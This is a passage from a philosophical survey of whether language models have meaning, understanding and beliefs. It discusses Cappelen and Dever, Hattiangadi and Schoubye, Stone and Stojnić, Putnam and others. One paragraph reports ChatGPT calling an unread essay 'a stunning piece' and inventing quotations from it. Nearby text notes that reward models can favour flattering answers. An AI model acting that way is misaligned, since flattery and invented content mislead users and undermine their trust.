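- **Raters.** People rate a model's answers during posttraining, and their intentions might carry over to its words. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this training could probably coin names just as well.
- **Developers.** A precise thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its makers intended its readings to stand for temperatures. The developers of a chatbot might have a similarly general intention. But suppose another team built an identical model only to calculate how probable sentences are. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that one model's coined names would refer and the other's would not.
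- **Users.** The person who wrote the prompt might intend the name to refer to whoever best fits the description. But the same prompt could come from a program that generates prompts at random, and the name would still seem to refer.
- **Readers.** In their earlier work on externalism, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever let meaning depend on what readers could come to know. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising of the four, but they doubt that it excludes enough. Suppose a frog evolved to make a noise that sounded like "rain" only on nights before it rained. A listener could learn something about the weather from the frog, but the frog would not be using the English word.

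The objection about developers is weaker than it looks. Suppose one manufacturer makes a dial as a thermometer and another makes an identical dial as an ornament. The two dials can differ in the same way, and it doesn't seem odd to say that only the thermometer reports the temperature. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends an account of this kind, on which the names a model uses get their reference from the intentions behind its design.

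Another reply is to deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* gives the most radical version of this reply. It holds that no model output has literal meaning, because models lack the necessary intentions. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a narrower version, on which most of a model's sentences have derivative meaning but the names it coins do not refer. They object, though, that this version still treats apparently meaningful text as meaningless. That may not be a serious problem, since a reader can enjoy the puzzle and guess "Robespierre" whether or not the name already referred to him.

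It is also unclear whether GPT-4 had Robespierre in mind. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined with Robespierre, so the political career that GPT-4 described does not single him out. One test would be to ask many times, from the same point in the conversation, where Marion Starlight was born. If the answer is always Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, something in the model had probably settled on him. If it is sometimes Saint-Just's birthplace, the model may only have been keeping to a description that fits several people.

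Even consistent answers would not have to come from an intention. The model might have an internal state that represents Robespierre and guides what it writes, but nothing that works as a belief or a desire. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge this possibility in an earlier version of their paper, and accept that coined names are evidence for such representations too. This is the most serious rival to their explanation, because it predicts the same answers while assuming less about the model. An interpretationist can reply that a system with the right pattern of behaviour has beliefs and intentions, whatever internal states produce the pattern. But the argument then rests mostly on interpretationism, and the coined name adds little for someone who rejects that view.

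The earlier version also has an argument for people who are merely unsure about interpretationism. Let A be the claim that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and let I be interpretationism. A person's overall confidence in A should be:

P(A) = P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)

Suppose she gives interpretationism a probability of 30 percent. She thinks A is 50 percent likely if interpretationism is true and 10 percent likely if it is false, so her overall confidence in A is 22 percent. She then learns about coined names. If this raises the 50 percent to 70 percent and the other figures stay the same, her overall confidence rises to 28 percent. The argument is valid, but the size of the increase depends on how much evidence coined names add to the evidence from everything else models do. Someone who had already seen models solve word problems and answer questions about imaginary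 professors might hardly change her mind.

### The Whole Hog argument

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much stronger conclusion. They argue that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. Their argument does not start from a theory of belief, or from data about how models work. It starts from what they regard as a simple observation: if we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us that the capital is Paris. It can also suggest things to do on a weekend there, and correct itself when we point out a mistake. They then use a series of connections between mental features to reach the rest of a mind. A critic could refuse most of these connections:

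| If a system... | ...then it... | A critic could reply that... |
|---|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what English words and sentences mean | a model can respond suitably to a question without knowing what the words mean |
| reliably gives correct answers on a topic | knows things about the topic | a calculator reliably gives correct sums but knows no arithmetic |
| knows something | believes it | a nervous student may know a date but have too little confidence in it to believe it |
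| answers questions | performs actions | a talking clock produces answers without doing anything intentionally |
| performs actions | has intentions | people sometimes drum their fingers without intending to |
| has intentions | has goals | (this is very hard to deny) |
| chooses actions to reach its goals and answers to fit questions | can reason | a program could select suitable responses from a menu |

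Cappelen and Dever use the term "atomist" for a critic who accepts that models answer questions but refuses to attribute anything further to them, such as knowledge. They reply that we routinely treat correct answers as evidence of knowledge. Teachers rely on this when they set exams, and if someone tells us who directed a French film, we may go back to her with other questions about French cinema. An atomist who accepts this evidence for people but not for models has to explain the difference. The atomist also has to explain why a model keeps getting answers right if it knows nothing.

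Cappelen and Dever do not claim that the connections hold without exception. They treat correct answers as evidence of knowledge in the way that standing over a corpse with a knife is evidence of murder. Some people found like that are innocent, but that possibility alone gives a detective no reason to let the suspect go. Cappelen and Dever use the same comparison to answer stories such as Bender and Koller's octopus, which they think show at most that the evidence could mislead us.

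A long argument is riskier if its steps have exceptions. This one has four steps, from answering to acting, intending, having goals and reasoning. If each step were 90 percent reliable and the steps failed independently, the conclusion would follow only about 66 percent of the time. Cappelen and Dever would deny that the steps are independent, because they think the parts of a mind support each other. For instance, we have more reason to attribute beliefs to something that also acts. But this dependence can also weaken their argument, because if models are unusual enough for one connection to fail, the others may well fail too.

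A critic's most important choice is how to understand the word "answer". Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that people answer questions for a reason. If answering in this full sense requires wants and beliefs, then the connections between answering and having a mind hold, but nobody can see that ChatGPT answers questions without already seeing that it has a mind. In a thinner sense, something answers a question if it produces a suitable response. ChatGPT obviously does this, but so does a talking clock, and nothing follows about whether ChatGPT has intentions. Cappelen and Dever need a sense of "answer" in which ChatGPT obviously answers questions and the connections still hold.

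### Whether the observation begs the question

They consider the objection that starting with "ChatGPT understands questions" assumes what they want to prove. They reply that evidence can be good even if it will not persuade an opponent. Someone who really had seen the Loch Ness monster would have excellent evidence that it existed, although offering it to a person who doubted all sightings would be pointless. No starting point will convince everybody, but most people at least share theirs before they adopt a theory of the mind.

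They also object to first finding out what understanding is and then checking whether models have it. Biologists studied frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on the grammar. This is a good defence of starting with observation, but it is less useful for hard cases. People who went by appearances could recognise herring as fish, but they also wrongly classed whales as fish.

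Cappelen and Dever offer an argument from our track record for sceptics who won't accept the observation. People are excellent at telling which things have minds, and Cappelen and Dever would put our accuracy at well over 99 percent. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object. A vast number of people have talked to language models and judged that the models understand them. They conclude that these judgments are strong evidence that the models do understand, and that we should believe it unless something counts against it.

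But our record of recognising minds comes mostly from a time when only people could hold a long conversation. We may be good at recognising people and animals rather than minds as such. Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. However, the author of a story can decide that a creature has thoughts, so we can't check whether readers have detected them correctly.

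Their discussion of ELIZA also supports their argument less than they suggest. They accept that it briefly fooled some people, but say that users soon noticed something was wrong. In their main example, a company vice-president who didn't know he was using ELIZA called the exchange "ridiculous" after four of its sentences and asked to talk in person. Since he asked to talk in person, he presumably still thought he was dealing with a human, and was irritated by the conversation without realizing that ELIZA had no mind.

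### Loose talk and pretence

Another objection is that people speak loosely when they say ChatGPT understood them, as they do when they say dinner will be ready in an hour. Cappelen and Dever reply with several tests. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators can really be angry. Someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will not take it back, and will probably add details about the route. We can say dinner will be ready in roughly an hour, but we can't say ChatGPT "roughly answered" a question to mean that it did something close to answering. We can also say Simon and ChatGPT both answered, although nobody thinks Simon answered only in a loose sense. And if the talk were loose, we would expect people to have a more precise description to fall back on, but they rarely use one.

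These tests make it unlikely that people are speaking loosely, but people could be speaking literally and still mean something that doesn't require a mind. A driver who says her satnav told her to turn left won't take it back either, and she can add that her passenger told her the same thing. She doesn't think the satnav believes anything about the road. Stone and Stojnić point out that we also say a test or a search "found" something. Cappelen and Dever don't rely only on how people talk. They also appeal to users' experience of a conversation in which the model seems to understand them. Many users do have that experience, but it is open to the same doubts as the judgements people base on it.

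In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) proposes that chatbot users are engaged in a kind of make-believe. On Cappelen and Dever's account of the proposal, a model's text works like a prop in a children's game. When children hold a tea party with leaves for cups, pouring water onto a leaf counts as filling a cup in the game. Likewise, when a model outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it counts in the game as having said so. Cappelen and Dever reply that people don't think they are pretending. They add that games end and players can change the rules, for example by deciding that a broken stick is still a whole sword, whereas nobody decides that ChatGPT's sentence about Madrid was really a question about films. This reply is convincing against the claim that most users are pretending, but it doesn't show that users' sincere beliefs are true.

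### How much internal structure each argument needs

None of these arguments requires a particular internal state for each belief. Lederman and Mahowald say this about interpretationism and consider it an advantage, since aliens with very different brains could presumably have beliefs too. Cappelen and Dever say their answers don't depend on the details of how ChatGPT works. Narrow dispositionalists may require more if they count cognitive dispositions, because some internal states must then tend to lead to others. Schwitzgebel's version adds conscious experience but doesn't specify which mechanisms must produce it.

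Facts about internal structure can still matter. An interpretationist has to withdraw the attribution if researchers find a better explanation of the behavior, as they did for ELIZA. Cappelen and Dever allow that a critic could outweigh the original evidence by showing that models lack some feature that minds need.

Ned Block's imaginary machine, often called Blockhead, raises a problem for interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour. Blockhead stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length, and only looks up the next one. By Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria, attributing beliefs to it might be the best explanation of its behaviour, because the list of replies would be far too long for anyone to use. An interpretationist therefore has to accept that Blockhead has beliefs or add a condition about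 how a believer works inside. Cappelen and Dever can avoid this choice by treating conversation as evidence of a mind and allowing that the evidence could mislead in a strange enough case.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Schwitzgebel's 2011 estimate that probably most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism about belief. On that view, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. So if nothing inside Blockhead represents Paris, it has no beliefs about Paris, even if it talks about the city well.

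## The case that these accounts claim too much

Of the four claims about language models, the easiest to support is that their outputs are meaningful. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reject even that one. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
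2. Language models cannot plausibly have these intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

If they are right, a chatbot that writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has not written anything true or false.

### Why meaning might need intentions

Suppose Sita sees a dark shape in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, which suggests that her intention helps to determine what her word means.

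Pronouns and comparisons raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will picture Maya in the glasses, but the second sentence could also mean that Sita was wearing hers to see that far. If Malik is five years old and measures 130 centimetres, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but not if she means people in general.

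These examples show at most that intentions select among meanings that the words already have. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words by pointing out that the same marks could belong to many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. They argue that a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, which requires some beliefs about what the words mean and an intention to express something with them.

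The necessary intention does not have to be conscious or sophisticated. A child who has never thought about conventions can have one concept for the animal called a bat and another for a cricket bat. If a thought containing the first concept leads her to say "bat", she has the necessary intention.

### Why models might lack them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing like this happens in a language model, for several reasons. Tokens are frequent strings of characters and often don't match units of meaning. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, and no one could tell from the numbers alone that they stand for language. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train goes and says so. A model, in their view, has only memories of which tokens tend to occur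 together.

They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only of the initial embedding. In later layers the activations for the two meanings differ, as Stone and Stojnić point out for the two words spelled "racket". A model therefore has internal states that could serve as Sita's two concepts. Whether they do depends on what those states represent and how they affect the output. To claim that a model remembers only patterns among tokens is to assume that these states represent nothing else, and Othello-GPT is some reason to doubt that.

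Stone and Stojnić have a better argument for the second premise. In posttraining, developers often use a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Nothing guarantees that its scores consistently favour texts that convey a particular claim. They might favour certain words instead. Suppose someone asks a flatterer, "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P." If the right answer is Q, the flatterer says "Yes, it's Q," even though this contradicts the asker. Moreover, according to Paul Grice's influential 1957 account, a speaker intends to affect her hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. It is unclear what it would mean for a reward model to require such an intention.

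This argument still rests on how developers train models. A trained model might form something like an intention to convey a claim because doing so tends to earn high scores. But nobody has shown that current models have intentions of the kind Grice described, and Piantadosi and Hill's argument that models intend their words in a weaker sense doesn't show this either.

### Deference and conceptual roles as substitutes

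Externalists hope that deference to human speakers can replace intentions in determining what words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that deference sometimes does this. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and her word will mean whatever the speaker's did. But like Ostertag, they agree with Kripke that deference itself requires an intention. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, for example, is not deferring to anyone.

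Cappelen and Dever's earlier book offered a version without intentions, in which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people share the name Muhammad. If a model has one representation for all of them, that representation may have no main source, or its main source may be the boxer Muhammad Ali. In the second case, the name refers to him even when the system is telling another Muhammad his credit score. Activations that vary with context also weaken this objection, but the training text contains no information about a customer nobody has written about.

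Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection to conceptual roles concerns the word "and". A model might always use the word as logic requires, moving from two sentences to their conjunction and back. An AND-gate, an electronic circuit that produces a high voltage only if both inputs are high, follows the same pattern, yet it need not mean anything. They conclude that the pattern amounts to the concept of conjunction only if the items it connects already express claims that can be true or false.

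This is a good objection to building meaning out of logical words alone, but Piantadosi and Hill expect the concepts in a large network to acquire meaning together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on their argument about intentions to show that the items a model connects do not express claims, so they have not given an independent reason to reject conceptual roles.

### Why the outputs still seem meaningful

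If an ant's trail happened to spell out the sentence about the bat, Sita would automatically read it as English, even if she knew an ant had made it. In effect, she would be pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning", and they think users attribute it to chatbots all the time.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this idea to explain how people can learn from meaningless text. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The text is relevant and true only if "bat" stands for the animal, so she interprets it that way and gains some knowledge. She has not learned it from testimony, because nobody has asserted anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how such knowledge works.

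Their explanation covers why the reader chooses that interpretation, but not why the output is so often true under it. If an ant's trails happened to spell out true sentences, that would be luck, but a chatbot's accuracy must have something to do with the people who wrote the training text and with what the model preserves of their writing. Lederman and Mahowald's account of derivative meaning starts from this connection.

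Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Rachel Carson meant, but they deny that a language model does the same. In their thought experiment, a community speaks a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly have the same weights and produce the same outputs. They argue that the model therefore responds to the statistics of the text and not to whether it is intelligible. But a photocopier doesn't respond to intelligibility either, and its copies are still meaningful. The objection is therefore persuasive only for new sentences, which have no original.

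### Keeping meaning and dropping intentions

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as being over which of three incompatible claims to reject: that chatbot text is meaningful, that text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever insist that chatbots do have communicative intentions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires them, even for people.

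In one of their examples, a doctor wants his patient Mary to have her medication at six. His watch shows four o'clock, so he points to her room and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven and can fairly say that she followed instructions. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that she had only imagined the message meant something.

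The examples show that words can mean something other than what a speaker had in mind. But both doctors were trying to communicate in English, so the examples don't show that words could have meaning if their producer had no intentions at all. Sita's bat also suggests that a speaker's intentions sometimes determine what the words mean, even when hearers would naturally interpret them differently.

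The evidence about pronouns is stronger. People who read "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" think the writer has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, and they still think so if the writer explains that she meant Thatcher. If the writer's intention determined whom "her" refers to, the explanation should remove the apparent error. This supports Stone and Stojnić's view that linguistic rules determine the reference. A chatbot's text can fit such rules whether or not the chatbot has intentions.

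The argument from intention therefore doesn't establish that every chatbot output is meaningless. It is a more convincing reason to doubt that chatbots assert or tell us anything, since telling someone something plausibly involves intending to. Stone and Stojnić treat whether chatbots do this as a separate question from whether their text has meaning.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that chatbot text can be objectionable even when it is true. In the conversation with Amanda Guinzburg, ChatGPT called an essay it had not retrieved "a stunning piece" and quoted lines she had never written. Even if a future chatbot could really judge essays and found one stunning, extravagant flattery would still encourage the essay's author to rely too much on the chatbot. ChatGPT also offered to help write a letter that Guinzburg had not asked for. Stone and Stojnić compare this with the design of slot machines,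 which keeps people playing.

### Word statistics and understanding

Someone who grants that chatbot text is meaningful can still deny that the model understands it. Titus (2024) argues in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain how those states change and what the system does. She calls this the Functioning Criterion. It does not require consciousness or a body. To apply it, we ask whether the system's behaviour is easier to explain by its sensitivity to meaning or to something else that tends to accompany meaning.

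Titus's alternative explanation is statistics about where words occur. Word2Vec, a program from 2013, learned a list of numbers for each word by predicting the words near it. "Policeman" and "man" get similar lists partly because either could come before "found the suspect". This similarity in how people position words often goes along with a similarity in meaning, because people position words according to what they mean. Titus thinks that later models, including ChatGPT, exploit the same correlation with far more sophisticated methods. On this view, their text reflects the understanding of the people who wrote the training data.

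One reply is that sensitivity to such statistics is all there is to sensitivity to meaning. Titus rejects this because it would misdescribe human understanding. She finds another reply more promising, that a network becomes sensitive to meaning as a way of predicting text. But she thinks a causal study of BERT, an earlier language model, is not strong evidence of this, and she doubts that ChatGPT's additional training changed its workings enough to make it sensitive to meaning.

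The Functioning Criterion is reasonable and close to Goldstein and Levinstein's requirement that representations affect behaviour in ways that resemble reasoning. Titus's verdict is less secure because it depends on the evidence available in 2023 and on the idea that training for prediction makes the statistical explanation more likely. The experiments on Othello-GPT support a different explanation in one narrow domain, but the evidence for it in ordinary language is much weaker. Titus can still reasonably ask for evidence that a model is sensitive to meaning on a given subject, and fluent text alone does not provide it.

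### When the word "belief" is appropriate

Many readers thought Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) took a harder line. He wrote that a bare-bones model "does not really know anything", because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he regrets that his wording was so easy to misread, and says he never meant that models are *just* predictors and so cannot have beliefs. Following Wittgenstein's later work, he asks when it is appropriate to use words like "belief" and avoids claims about what a model ultimately is.

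Shanahan thinks the word "belief" belongs originally to people and animals, who find things out and adjust what they do. A person asked whether a pot is full can walk over, look inside and report back, but a chatbot that only exchanges text has no way to check. The model inside the chatbot does even less, since it only assigns probabilities for another program to use. Shanahan is willing to speak of the knowledge encoded in such a model but finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs. He sees no harm in saying loosely that a chatbot "thinks" a colleague wrote a certain paper. He also thinks less caution is needed as developers add images, tools such as web search, and finally a robot body or a character in a virtual world.

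On this account, "belief" suits many current systems better than it suited the chatbots of 2022, because these newer systems can examine a photograph of the pot or run code and respond to the result. The warning still applies to what people infer from the word. A user who hears that a chatbot believes something may expect it to check the facts as a person would, but it may be unable to.

### Arguments from how models work

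In popular debate, sceptics often say that a chatbot is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever call this the "Just an X" fallacy, and it closely resembles Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed cotton and linen and is still valuable. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains what a model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that a sceptic who leaves understanding off the list of things to explain is assuming what she wants to prove.

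*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sceptic who says mental states are unnecessary to explain a model's behaviour has to show that the mental explanation competes with the technical one and that the technical one is better. Explaining people's behaviour in terms of neurons doesn't usually lead us to deny that they have beliefs. And predicting what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a reasoning task. The technical explanation is also uninformative, because "it predicts the next token" fits any output. The hypothesis that a model can work out what other people believe at least predicts that it will succeed on new stories about people with false beliefs.

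Grzankowski and colleagues allow that one argument of this kind is plausible. Training text is full of people describing their conscious experiences, which may completely explain why a model produces similar descriptions. By the same reasoning, a chatbot writing "I believe" is poor evidence that it has a belief, because its training text contains countless sentences that begin that way.

Other sceptics argue that a model's origins rule out a mental state. They need to show that the state requires a certain kind of history and that models lack it. Grzankowski and colleagues think both are hard to show. For example, a model might learn to represent what readers think from the ratings it receives in posttraining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye do argue for their requirement, so critics have to answer their examples rather than dismiss their view as a "Just an X" fallacy.

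### Arguments from failure

Cappelen and Dever also describe a "performance–existence fallacy", the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations, but they have minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that humans have no memory because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

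The label covers too much, because failure can be good evidence that a system lacks a particular ability. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. She obviously has a mind, but she probably doesn't understand arithmetic and may have memorised the tutor's questions. The same reasoning can count against a model if lacking the ability best explains its failure.

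A model's errors often have an explanation other than a lack of understanding. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 models gave that answer even when the riddle was altered to say that the mother had died. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, without noticing that the question should name Noah. A few errors like these show that a system sometimes relies on a familiar pattern, not that it never reasons. Failures are stronger evidence against reasoning when they are widespread and follow trivial changes of wording.

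### From a partial likeness to a full mental state

A more general criticism applies to several of the positive accounts. An author adopts a theory of some mental state, finds that models meet some of its conditions, and concludes that they have the state. The theory might be wrong, and the likeness might be too slight to support the conclusion. As Stone and Stojnić note, citing the philosopher Nelson Goodman, any two things are alike in some respects.

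The criticism is fair when an author relies on a permissive theory, such as narrow dispositionalism, and concludes without qualification that chatbots have beliefs. It is less fair to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who claim only that some internal states refer to things, or to Goldstein and Levinstein, who call the evidence about dispositions to act inconclusive. Cappelen and Dever do conclude that ChatGPT has a full mind, but they don't assume a theory of belief, so their argument depends on whether we can trust the initial observation.

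Grzankowski and colleagues defend a position they call modest inflationism. They treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to chatbots as evidence that chatbots have them, though further research could overturn that evidence. They think it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to chatbots, because these states require little on some plausible theories, such as Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism about belief. They are much more cautious about attributing consciousness.

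They recognise that their own view could be accused of claiming too much. If Fodor's theory is false, it is unclear why meeting its conditions would justify saying that a model has beliefs. If they mean only that models have beliefs as Fodor defines them, the claim becomes trivial once models meet the definition. They answer that even if the theory is incomplete as an account of human belief, which may also involve self-awareness or emotion, it could still identify a simpler but real mental state, which they call an "F-belief".

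The answer works only if the qualification is kept. A person who discovers that she was wrong about Australia's capital may feel embarrassed, but a model with an F-belief about Canberra need not feel anything. A sceptic could also accept that such states exist but decline to call them mental, and Grzankowski and colleagues do little to rule this out. They propose, as a working hypothesis, that models sometimes have F-beliefs. Testing this requires evidence about which internal states models have and what those states do, which people's willingness to speak of a chatbot's beliefs can't provide.

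## Whether relations among representations can settle what they are about

If a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, those relations should bear on what the concept refers to. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relations "allows you to determine the reference" of a word. The main objection is that different things can stand in the same relations. A model's concept of a coconut might have all the right relations to its other concepts, but the same pattern might fit some other set of things just as well.

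### Three items and their distances

Suppose a system has three internal states, A, B and C, which stand for three towns spaced a mile apart along a straight north-south road. We want to work out which state stands for which town, but we know only that A and B are a distance of 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 2 apart. B must stand for the middle town, because only B is at a distance of 1 from both of the others. But A could stand for the northern town and C for the southern one, or the other way round, because swapping A and C leaves every distance the same.

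Now suppose the distance between B and C is 1.5, and the distances between the towns are also 1, 1.5 and 2. The table shows what happens to the distances when the states change places. Each entry gives the distances from first place to second, second to third, and first to third.

| States in first, second and third place | Distances if BC = 1 | Distances if BC = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (original) | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
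| C, B, A | 1, 1, 2 | 1.5, 1, 2 |
| B, A, C | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1.5 |
| A, C, B | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1.5, 1 |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 1 | 1.5, 2, 1 |
| C, A, B | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1.5 |

Two of the orders fit the towns when BC is 1, but only the original order fits when BC is 1.5. In that case, we can match each state to its town from the distances alone. In general, a rearrangement π preserves the structure if d(i, j) = d(π(i), π(j)) for every pair of items i and j.

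Irregular structures therefore leave less doubt than regular ones about what they represent. A human vocabulary has tens of thousands of words with very uneven relations, and it may be impossible to rearrange them all and keep every relation intact. Some pairs, such as "left" and "right", are nearly interchangeable, but even they relate differently to other words, since most people write with the right hand.

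### Newman and Putnam

The example assumed that the states stand for towns and that distance in miles is the relation to compare. The mathematician Max Newman showed how much depends on such assumptions in his 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world.

Take any three things, such as a teapot, a violin and Portugal, and pair them with A, B and C. Then define the "pseudo-distance" between two of the things as the distance between the states they are paired with. If f is the pairing, the definition is:

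d*(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

The teapot and the violin are now 1 apart, the violin and Portugal are 1.5 apart, and the teapot and Portugal are 2 apart, so they have exactly the same structure as the three states. We can do the same for any structure, however irregular, as long as there are enough things. If someone tells us only that some things, under some relations, share the structure of a model's concepts, we learn almost nothing except that there are at least as many things as concepts. Adding more relations doesn't help, because we can define a counterpart for each of them.

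Hilary Putnam applied a similar construction to language in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Suppose we let "Canberra" refer to Lyon and "Lyon" refer to Canberra. The sentence "Canberra is in Australia" stays true if we also reinterpret "is in Australia" so that it applies to Lyon and not to Canberra. If we pair off everything in the world and adjust every name and predicate to match, every sentence keeps its truth value. So even a complete list of the true sentences wouldn't settle what their words refer to. Putnam argued that adding the sentence "'Canberra' refers to the city that causes people to use the name" wouldn't help, because we can reinterpret "causes" as well.

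David Lewis replied in 1984 that a causal connection can fix reference just by existing, whether or not anyone describes it. He also held that some properties and relations are more natural than others, and that reference favours the more natural ones. Being a mile apart is a natural relation between towns, unlike pseudo-distance, which we made up to get the right answer. If reference has to respect natural relations, that rules out most of the rival interpretations.

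Appealing to naturalness is a fairly small concession for someone who explains meaning by internal relations, since it doesn't require any contact between a system and what it represents. But it means that the relations among the system's states aren't enough by themselves to settle what those states are about.

### Twin Earth and two-factor theories

Naturalness doesn't help decide what "water" refers to on Twin Earth, since H₂O and the XYZ in Twin Earth's rivers are both natural kinds. "Water" could have the same role in people's thinking on the two planets and still refer to different liquids, so Putnam concluded that what goes on in people's heads does not determine what their words refer to.

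The argument also applies to models. Imagine that by 1750 the two planets had produced exactly the same texts. If two copies of a network started with the same weights and were trained in the same way, one on each planet's texts, they would end up identical, with all the same relations among their internal states. If "water" refers to H₂O in one copy's output and to XYZ in the other's, something other than those relations must make the difference.

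This is awkward for Piantadosi and Hill, who count reference as an optional part of conceptual role, because a link between a word and the liquid in a river is not a relation among internal states. They could mean that *information* about reference, such as the belief that water is H₂O, is part of a concept's role, but people in 1750 had no such information and presumably still referred to water.

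Defenders of conceptual roles answer this in two main ways. Gilbert Harman let roles extend outside the head, so that the role of "water" includes its connections with the stuff people see and drink. The word then has different roles on the two planets. Ned Block and others preferred a two-factor theory, in which a word's role inside the head is one part of its meaning and its reference is the other. The inner role explains why thirsty people on both planets go to the tap, and reference explains why the same sentence about the chemistry of "water" can be true on one planet and false on the other.

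The two-factor theory suits language models well because it lets us ask about each factor separately. A model could have much of a concept's inner role, and we could still ask whether history, causal connections or training give the concept a reference. But Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked in 1992 what keeps the two factors together. If the factors are independent, a thought could apparently have the inner role of "4 is a prime number" and the truth conditions of "water is wet". A two-factor theorist has to explain why that doesn't happen.

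### Holism

Fodor and Lepore also raised the objection from holism, which applies if every relation contributes to a concept's meaning. Suppose Ann believes that cats make good pets and Bob does not. Their concepts of a cat then have different roles, so they are different concepts. It becomes hard to say what Ann and Bob disagree about, or how Bob could change his mind about cats without ending up with a different concept. Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, no two people would share a concept.

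The result would be even stranger for models. Each further round of training changes a model's weights and probably alters many relations among its internal states, so a chatbot would lose its concept of a cat whenever its developers trained it further. No model could share a concept with a person either.

One reply is that only some relations, such as the one between being a cat and being an animal, determine the content of the concept, and the rest are just beliefs about cats. Fodor and Lepore, following W. V. Quine, doubted that there is a principled way to draw this line. A more popular reply is that concepts don't have to be identical. Ann and Bob agree on nearly everything about cats, so their concepts are similar enough for them to understand each other and disagree.

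Fodor and Lepore objected that this only postpones the problem. To call two networks of concepts similar, we seem to need a way to match the parts of one to the parts of the other, and that matching looks like the sameness of concepts we were trying to do without.

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell gave a practical answer for neural networks in 2000. They presented the same set of items to two networks, recorded how far apart each network placed every pair, and compared the two lists of distances. This works even if the networks differ in size and no unit in one has a counterpart in the other. It measures how similar the roles of representations are, at least for the part of a role that distances capture. The method still needs a shared set of items to match the networks up, and researchers have since tried to remove that requirement.

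### Colour words

The same kind of comparison can test whether a text-only model's concepts share a structure with something outside language. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues did this for colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people, and placed them in a standard three-dimensional space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For each of 18 common colour names, such as "red", they then averaged the positions of all the samples that people had given that name.

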